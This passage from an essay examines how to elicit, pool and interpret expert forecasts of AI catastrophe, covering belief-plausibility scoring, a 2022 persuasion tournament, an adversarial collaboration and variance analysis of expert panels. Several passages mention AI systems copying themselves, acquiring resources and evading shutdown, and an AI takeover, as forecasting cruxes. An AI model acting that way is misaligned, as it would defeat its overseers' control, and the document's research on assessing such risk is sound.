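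Lohn admits that such rules can give paradoxical results. One investigator might be 99% sure that a cyberattack caused a blackout and give a storm 1%, while another is 99% sure of equipment failure and also gives a storm 1%. Dempster's rule would then make the storm certain, because it is the only cause that both consider possible.

### The five experts answer two more questions

When experts have read the same evidence, as AI experts mostly have, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for C, does the same for N and I, and rescales the three results so they add up to 1. The regulator can try this by asking its panel two of Lohn's questions, how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The table shows one set of invented answers that fits the five probabilities.

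| Expert's probability | Belief (C) | Certainty of no catastrophe (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility (C + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 89.91% | 10% | 10.09% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 4% | 76% | 20% | 24% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 90% | 92% |
| 60% | 48% | 32% | 20% | 68% |
| Pooled: 4.4% | 2.1% | 45.9% | 52% | 54.1% |

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds also gives a pooled probability of 4.4%, because both methods average the ratio of C to N. The pooled probability would still be 4.4% if all five experts had claimed to know everything relevant, but Plausibility would then be 4.4% as well. A policymaker who saw only the pooled probability couldn't tell how well the experts think they understand the risk.

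The individual answers are even more useful. The experts who answered 1% and 20% fall on opposite sides of the regulator's 2% threshold, but both say they lack nine tenths of what they would need to know, so the 1% offers little reassurance. The expert who answered 0.1% claims to have strong evidence that there will be no catastrophe, and the regulator should ask what that evidence is.

The extra numbers don't settle what the regulator should do, because the pooled Belief is barely above the 2% threshold, the Plausibility is far above it, and Lohn gives no rule for choosing between them. The probability also depends on a convention, because C/(C + N) leaves ignorance out. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes seems just as natural, and would give 28% instead of 4.4%.

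Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had less practice. He aims to communicate risk better rather than measure it more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor could raise the same objections to his numbers. But he uses his two questions to ask experts for evidence on each side, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes the public.

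### Replies from forecasters

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a Metaculus employee, argues that people who decline to give numbers still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. These positions raise the questions of how much the risk would increase and what range the policies should suit.

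They can avoid answering when a policy is cheap enough to be worthwhile under every estimate, but a regulator deciding on the $1 billion rule can't. This reply therefore works against anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral. It doesn't help with legitimacy, because the companies already know that the regulator is relying on some number and want to know why the regulator should use that one.

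Another reply is that expressing risk in words is worse than using numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave widely varying interpretations of the same expressions of likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor's own word "negligible" is just as open to interpretation. Yet readers can also interpret a number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. The number at least made the misunderstanding visible, but stating a guess clearly doesn't justify it, so this reply doesn't meet the demand for reasons either.

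Numbers also let other people check whether someone's views are consistent. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a present risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said "very unlikely" and "more worried".

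Forecasters also argue that numerical forecasts can be tracked over time and scored later. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Commentators contradicted one another during the same weeks. This example supports forecasting, but the question was resolved within three months. The proposal for AI is to track who is consistently wrong about nearer developments, which would help only if skill at forecasting those carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

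Scoring could partly answer the argument about legitimacy, because people accept forecasts from a source that has often been right. Most people accept storm warnings, for example, without asking for the equations behind them. But the thought experiment about F and G shows why an ordinary track record can't provide this kind of trust for forecasts of extinction.

A more promising suggestion in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* is to agree in advance on warning signs and red lines. A government could announce that a rule will take effect if, say, an AI system disables part of a power grid. The government would still have to explain why that event matters, but companies could see whether it had happened. Nobody would have to accept a probability of extinction first.

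The demand for reasons also applies to governments that do nothing. A reader told Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The philosopher Carissa Véliz shares their doubts about the forecasts, but in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) she points out that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions. Those at risk can reasonably reject a company's belief that its next system is safe. This weakens the case for putting the whole burden of proof on the side that wants restrictions.

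Narayanan and Kapoor have a better defence, which is that some policies burden people much more than others. In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept expected-value calculations for pandemics and criticise governments for ignoring a 2019 report that put adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At that price, people who disagree widely about the probability can still support the same policy. They are much less likely to agree on a ban on open models, which would heavily burden some people to reduce a risk they may not believe in.

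## Whether exchanging arguments brings experts together

A government that can't explain why it believes an estimate of 5% rather than 1% might hope that the experts will agree if they argue for long enough. People who favour the Delphi method expect the experts' estimates to move at least somewhat closer together. Questions with known answers are the easiest way to test whether this convergence makes a panel more accurate.

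Dalkey ran such tests at RAND in the 1960s, with students as panelists and questions whose answers he could look up in an almanac. He concluded from them that anonymous feedback was better than face-to-face discussion. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found that, in most comparisons, Delphi panels beat both the average of the members' first answers and ordinary discussion groups. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists who argue over something nobody can look up.

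Later experiments showed that opinions can converge without becoming more accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to answer the same factual questions five times. When students saw each other's estimates, their answers converged and their confidence rose, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues tested online groups in which each person saw the estimates of only a few others. The average estimate became more accurate, largely because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less.

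The spread of estimates alone can't show whether experts deferred to the group or were persuaded by a good reason. Suppose three people estimate 100, 160 and 220, and the true answer is 100. If each moves halfway to the average of 160 out of deference, they end at 130, 160 and 190. If instead the first person gives a good reason for 100 and keeps that answer, while the other two are partly persuaded and move halfway towards it, they end at 100, 130 and 160. The gap between the highest and lowest answers halves in both cases, from 120 to 60, but the average stays 60 too high in the first case and ends 30 too high in the second.

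There is no true answer to compare estimates of AI catastrophe with, so if a panel converges, the organiser has to ask why people changed their estimates. In the main AI studies so far, however, hardly anyone did.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to encourage experts and superforecasters to persuade one another. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary of its arguments. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

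In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. Their extinction estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, were 3% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but both dates turned out to be too late.

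Commentators and participants suggested several reasons why views had not moved. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with dozens of other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant said that discussion had tailed off. Another noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted to having been unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. If these explanations were right, a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have come closer to agreement.

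### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under neutral moderators. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, whom they expected to give a probability above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least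 a million years. This is much stricter than defining catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
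| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six gave policy news as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to respond. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth member had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, which seems to be a change of mind on the merits. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and the sixth gave no explanation.

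The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. The study also had no comparison group that made the same forecasts over the same two months without debating, so we can't tell how much of the concerned group's five-point fall would have happened anyway. The group's own explanations suggest that quite a lot of it would have.

A result like this is fairly normal for adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects in various fields, and found that they usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey reached only people who had finished a collaboration, so the true success rate, however defined, is probably lower than it suggests. The institute's study was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief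 updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### Whether the two sides had understood each other

Critics of the tournament would have expected views to shift more than they did. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

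At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants gave much the same list when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. The sceptics could likewise explain the concerned group's arguments that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system share human aims and that competition might make its developers careless.

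Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that ignorance of each other's arguments didn't cause the groups' disagreement. That seems about right, because someone can state an argument without seeing why anyone finds it compelling, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics also did most of the extra reading and worked more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, so the study is better evidence that sceptics can study the case for AI risk and remain sceptical than that concerned people can study the sceptical case and remain concerned.

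### How to score a crux

If the groups understood each other, perhaps they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and allotted about an hour to each of four questions, one of which extended to 2070.

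For every question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not. For instance, suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if they did. To be consistent with these figures, her estimate if they don't must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

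The value of information measures how much Alice expects to learn from the answer. It uses a standard measure of how uncertain someone is who gives an event the probability p:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is now 0.500. It would rise to 0.593 if she learned the answer was "yes" and fall to 0.435 if she learned it was "no". Weighting these by the probabilities of the two answers, 35% and 65%, gives 0.490, so learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. A question as informative as Alice's would still have ranked near the top of the concerned group's list.

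Many questions scored zero for their value as evidence about the catastrophe. In the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the study, a participant with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. She put the chance of the catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so the question had no value to her. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. This suggests that trading forecasts of economic growth may do little to settle arguments about AI risk.

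A very low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to change it. By the same consistency check that the one-in-a-million estimate of extinction failed, a sceptic at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%. The small changes expected among sceptics are therefore partly a result of arithmetic and needn't mean they are stubborn.

### Two people and one answer

A question can be informative to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. To measure this, the organisers scored each question by how much it should reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. If their probabilities are p and q, the disagreement amounts to

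(p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

which is the difference in probability multiplied by the difference in log-odds. The second factor ensures that a move from 0.1% to 1% counts for more than a move from 20% to 20.9%.

The best-performing question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows how two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael said the answer would affect their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe.

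| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would make both more worried, but it would raise Yael's estimate by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, widening the gap between them by a third.

The question still counts as one that brings them together, because a "no" is more likely. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The organisers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. With that weight the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before, and on the logarithmic measure the disagreement falls by 5.35%. (The report gives the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently because it takes 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

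Even this modest narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael sees a 31.5% chance of ending at 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of ending at 19.4%, which averages out to the 22.9% Yael started with. The same is true of anyone whose forecasts are consistent, since a person who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the gap to close. Blake does, because Blake thinks the finding is less likely and so expects Yael to end at about 21.1% on average. Each side of a dispute like this expects the evidence to favour its own view, and the predicted 5% narrowing is a compromise between the two expectations.

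Other questions should push people apart on average. One asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would say that their own estimates of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the estimate of a concerned participant called Riley would fall from 30% to 15%; otherwise it would rise to about 34%. A sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the researchers' shift a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which combine to just under 5%. At that probability, the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to nearly 33. The widening, like Blake and Yael's narrowing, comes from using the combined probability. With Riley's own probability, the expected gap would stay at 30 points.

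### How much the best cruxes would settle

The METR question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and no other question was best for more than seven. Still, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement for a typical pair. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming a little less worried if METR doesn't find these abilities.

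Participants also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would make people work harder on safeguards. Some of the concerned participants said they would become *less* worried, because it would show that somebody was testing AI systems well enough to catch the problem in time. If a concerned participant found the news reassuring and a sceptic found it alarming, their views would converge, but the answer would drive some other pairs further apart.

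Economic growth produced the same kind of split on a larger scale. Ten participants said they would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would lower it, and four said they would not change it. The concerned group was itself split six to five. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought AI powerful enough to cause it would be dangerous. Because experts interpret such growth in opposite ways, seeing it happen would not resolve much of their disagreement.

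If each participant could learn the answer to the question most useful to them, the median concerned participant would lose 5.3% of their uncertainty and the median sceptic 9.5%. The organisers didn't ask about several surprising answers arriving together, which might have a larger effect than these figures suggest, and better questions may also exist.

I put little weight on the exact percentages because the underlying answers were unstable. The concerned group's quick forecasts implied that two AI disasters of increasing size before 2030 would raise their median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. In the version they were asked to think about for an hour, the figure was 17%, below their starting estimate of 25%.

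### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median answers, which needn't add up to 100%.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
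|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave AI a 40% chance of causing serious harm over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Much of this agreement comes from widening the definition from existential catastrophe to a broader set of harms. The groups' final estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five for the broader set. The definition doesn't explain everything, though. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group still gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

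The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, giving this probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

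Debate did not produce this agreement, since nobody had persuaded anyone. The survey just showed that the original question had covered the part of the subject on which the groups differed most. The agreement also doesn't help a regulator very much, because someone who expects the harm in 2300 will reasonably want to spend money on different precautions from someone who expects it in 2040. There is also even less evidence to support forecasts for 3023 than the little there is for 2100.

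### Different ideas about what counts as evidence

The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

Both methods can seem careful and still give very different answers. If extinction requires five steps, and each has a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three things, and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These figures are invented, but they come very close to the two groups' starting medians, and none of the individual probabilities looks extreme. The groups disagree about what happens if nobody does anything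 special, and no forecast about 2030 bears directly on that.

The groups also trusted different people. Apart from the question that ran to 2070, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group it was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't react at all to a change in the researchers' views. Tribal loyalty isn't the only possible explanation, since someone whose judgement I trust will probably have changed their mind for a reason that would convince me too. Still, each group would discount changes of mind in the other camp. Organisers of future studies could reduce the problem by choosing questions that people outside both camps can judge.

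The study doesn't establish that disagreements of this sort are beyond argument, because the organisers saw the differences in worldview in people's comments and didn't test them separately. They could have asked the same 22 people about, say, long chains of reasoning in economics or the dangers of earlier technologies. If the sceptics were equally unpersuaded on those questions, and their caution had usually proved right, the concerned group would have a reason to reconsider.

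### When argument could still help

To judge whether another round is worthwhile, an organiser should first find out which part of the reasoning the experts disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Clearer wording or new evidence can settle some disputes but not moral ones, as the MIT panel's comments showed. Causal disputes, such as whether an AI system trained on human data will pick up human values, are easier to settle than moral ones but harder than definitional or factual ones, though an experiment may help.

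Asking for conditional probabilities is a good way to find out whether experts disagree about what a piece of evidence would mean or about how likely it is to appear. The two experts whose disagreement decided whether the regulator should adopt its $1 billion rule put the risk at 1% and 5%. Suppose both say that the risk is 8% if METR finds that AI systems can evade shutdown and 0.5% if it doesn't. Then the first must think the finding has about a 7% chance, and the second 60%. They agree about what the finding would mean, so they can usefully argue about how likely it is, perhaps by showing each other test results. If they still disagree after that, they will reach the same estimate once METR reports its result. The finding would also make a good red line for the regulator, since both experts would be well above the 2% threshold after it and below the threshold otherwise.

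Now suppose that both experts give the finding a 30% chance, but the first would stay at 1% whatever METR reports, while the second would go to 10% after a "yes" and to just under 3% after a "no". A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 4 percentage points to 9. They already agree on how likely the finding is, so discussing METR's tests further wouldn't help. They should discuss why an AI system that evades shutdown would or wouldn't be dangerous. Blake and Yael's disagreement is mostly of this second kind.

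If a panel does converge after such a discussion, the organiser still has to rule out conformity. One way is to divide the experts at random into three groups. Between rounds, the first group sees nothing, the second sees only the other experts' numbers, and the third sees the numbers with the reasons. Any change in the first group's estimates would show the effect of news and second thoughts, which the 2023 study couldn't measure. If the second group converged as much as the third, the reasons would have added nothing. If the third group converged more, the organiser could include some questions with known answers to check whether the people who changed their estimates had been wrong at first. Such a study would need far more than 22 people, each willing to spend many hours on it, but it would show whether reasons can change experts' estimates of AI risk.

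## Whether a wide spread shows that evidence is missing

When experts have argued for weeks and still put a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 60%, a natural explanation is that they lack evidence, because good evidence usually pulls estimates together whatever people believed at the start. Suppose two security experts are estimating how often a new AI system's attempts to break into a company's network would succeed. One starts at 10% and the other at 60%, and each gives that opinion as much weight as ten past attempts. A testing team then runs 20 simulated attacks, and 6 succeed. The first expert now in effect counts 7 successes in 30 attempts and the second counts 12, so their estimates become 23% and 40%. If the team instead ran 200 attacks and 60 succeeded, the estimates would be 29% and 31%. A remaining gap of 50 points would therefore suggest that nobody had run the tests.

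The MIT panel fits this pattern. Its members disagreed more about misalignment than about risks such as cybercrime, where they could start from past losses. But an organiser cannot tell from the answers alone how much evidence is missing, since experts can disagree when there is plenty of evidence, or agree because they are all ignorant in the same way.

### Splitting the variance

The pooled distribution, in which every expert's distribution gets equal weight, shows how the two kinds of uncertainty fit together. To draw a number X from it, we pick an expert at random and then draw from that expert's distribution. Let expert i's distribution have mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let m be the average of all the means. The distance of X from m has two parts:

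X − m = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

We square this and average over expert i's distribution. The first part contributes vᵢ and the second (mᵢ − m)². The cross term, 2(X − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m), averages to zero because X is on average equal to mᵢ. Averaging over the experts then gives

total variance = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − m)²

The first term is the average within-expert uncertainty, and the second measures the spread. The formula is called the law of total variance. The table applies it to two invented panels that estimate what percentage of companies will use AI agents in 2030.

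| | Divided panel | Agreed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' means | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Standard deviation of each expert | 5 | 20 |
| Average variance within experts | 25 | 400 |
| Variance between experts | 66.7 | 0 |
| Total variance | 91.7 | 400 |
| Total standard deviation | 9.6 | 20 |

Disagreement accounts for 73% of the variance in the divided panel and none in the agreed panel, but the agreed panel is twice as unsure. Someone who looked only at the spread would wrongly conclude that the divided panel was less sure.

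The split is harder to interpret for a yes-or-no event. For the five experts on AI catastrophe, the variance between experts is 0.051 out of a total of 0.143, or 36%. The other 64% is variance within experts, which doesn't measure ignorance. An expert who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads contributes the largest possible within-expert variance but knows everything useful about the coin. An organiser would have to ask the five in a separate question how much evidence they think they have, as Lohn suggests.

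### What LEAP found

LEAP has measured both parts of the variance for AI forecasts. To build the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as much-cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and research staff at policy institutes. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, which began in June 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The team weights the experts' answers to better represent the people it originally set out to invite, but this barely changes the results.

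Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background data and rules for deciding the outcome. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. For most quantities, experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The team fits a curve to each expert's estimates, pools the curves and splits the variance.

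Across all the questions where the variance could be divided, experts' uncertainty about their own estimates accounted for 49% of it and disagreement between experts for 51%. An analyst who counted only the spread of best estimates would therefore get a standard deviation about 71% of the total, because the square root of 0.51 is about 0.71.

One question asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist, and the median forecast for 2030 was 18%. The middle half of the experts' best estimates ran from 9% to 30%, close to a typical expert's own middle range of 9% to 28%. The total standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the within-expert share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. These figures imply that the standard deviation between experts grew from about 3.4 points to 15, and the standard deviation within experts from about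 4.6 to 16. Spread and uncertainty grew together as the forecasts reached beyond the available evidence, as expected from the opening argument.

The experts also forecast what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the pooled distribution widened from 1.1–6.8% for 2027 to 8.4–53.8% for 2040, but disagreement's share of the variance fell from 59% to 52%. Disagreement's share of the variance therefore doesn't show, on its own, how uncertain the experts are.

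The even split between the two parts is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on the curve that the team fits to three numbers from the middle of each expert's distribution, and the tails of that curve strongly affect the variance. If the experts are overconfident, as most were in Cooke's studies, they know less than the within-expert part suggests. Murphy and colleagues also warn that the pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since pooling well-calibrated distributions in this way gives a badly calibrated one.

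### Economists' attempts to use spread as a measure

Most surveys of economic forecasters asked only for best guesses, so economists had a practical reason to study whether the spread of those guesses could measure the forecasters' uncertainty. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros tested this using an American survey in which forecasters also assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation and output growth. The spread of the best guesses tended to rise when the forecasters' own distributions widened, but it generally understated how unsure they were.

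In 2010 Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained why the measure sometimes works. They divided each forecaster's error into a part peculiar to that person and a part that everyone shares, caused by events nobody foresaw. This gives, approximately,

uncertainty of a typical forecast = disagreement + variance of the shared shocks

Suppose the personal errors in forecasts of economic growth have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the shared shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point. The total uncertainty is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.1 points. If the economy becomes less stable and the shared shocks double in size, the total rises to about 2.1 points, but the disagreement between forecasters stays at 0.5. Lahiri and Sheng found that disagreement was a reliable guide to uncertainty in stable periods and a poor one when large shocks were common.

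AI forecasting seems closer to the second case, because an unexpected breakthrough or sudden stall would make nearly everyone wrong in the same direction, as happened with the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts in the 2022 tournament. A narrow spread of AI forecasts is therefore weak evidence that forecasters know what will happen.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

A wide spread can mislead too, because experts can disagree for at least four reasons. They may read the question differently, have seen different evidence, reason from different models or starting assumptions, or hold different values.

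Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, show how much forecasts can depend on how a question is read. The fourth survey, from December 2024, was published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098.

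These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Differences in evidence can hardly explain the gap, because both answers came from the same survey of the same research community. According to the survey's report, it is unclear why the gap is so large, though the differing definitions and question formats may contribute. Perhaps respondents thought of benchmarks when asked about tasks and of people such as nurses or judges when asked about occupations.

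The gap is also much larger than the effect of eight years of news about AI. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, while the choice of wording moved the answer by 56 years. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an even wider gap in the 2023 survey, where the two dates were 2047 and 2116.

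Half the experts on a panel might read a vague question as being about tasks, and half as being about occupations. If they agree about everything else, their answers will cluster around 2042 and 2098, and the standard deviation between the two groups will be 28 years. More research on AI wouldn't reduce that spread, but one clear sentence in the questionnaire might remove most of it. Even organisers who word their questions carefully can miss such problems. LEAP dropped a question about AI in school lessons from its analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it.

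### Evidence, models and values

A spread also arises when the evidence exists but only some of the experts have it. METR's staff have seen material inside Anthropic that outside experts have not. If the two groups disagree, the remedy is to release the material or let more people see it. A new research programme might only rediscover what METR already knows.

Experts who have seen the same evidence can still use different models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists and others to forecast the American economy, first without conditions and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI systems surpass people at many mental and physical tasks. The median forecast of annual growth was 2.5% without conditions, and the experts' forecast rose to around 4% under rapid progress. A breakdown of the variance in the experts' answers showed that they disagreed mainly about what highly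 capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

Research funders can use the source of a disagreement to decide which evidence to pay for. Two economists might both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance, but one thinks it would raise economic growth to 3% and the other to 12%. A better test of AI capabilities would not bring them closer, but data on what happens to output in the first industries that automate most of their work might.

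Starting assumptions matter most when there is little evidence. In an earlier study of growth and inflation forecasts in seven large economies, Lahiri and Sheng found that forecasters' initial beliefs explained much of their disagreement about the distant future. As the date being forecast approached, differences in how they interpreted the same news became more important. For questions about 2050 or 2100, much of the spread probably comes from differing initial beliefs, so the spread on these questions is a sign that evidence is scarce.

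An expert's values can affect the number she reports. Suppose two experts have the same belief about how many hospitals an AI-assisted attack would disable, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. One reports 50. The other thinks it is three times as bad to underestimate the damage as to overestimate it by the same amount. Her best report is the number she is 75% sure the truth won't exceed, which is about 63 if her distribution is a bell curve. The organiser then sees a gap of 13 hospitals between two experts who hold the same belief. Values also affect answers when a question uses a word like "severe" or "harm" without defining it, because each expert has to decide what counts.

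### Nine security experts

If a spread reflects missing evidence, and the experts know the evidence is missing, those whose estimates are far from everyone else's should be less sure of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to join an IDEA panel about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each question described a security task and asked the experts to assume that the attackers' AI system could solve it but nothing harder. The experts then estimated each part of the team's attack model.

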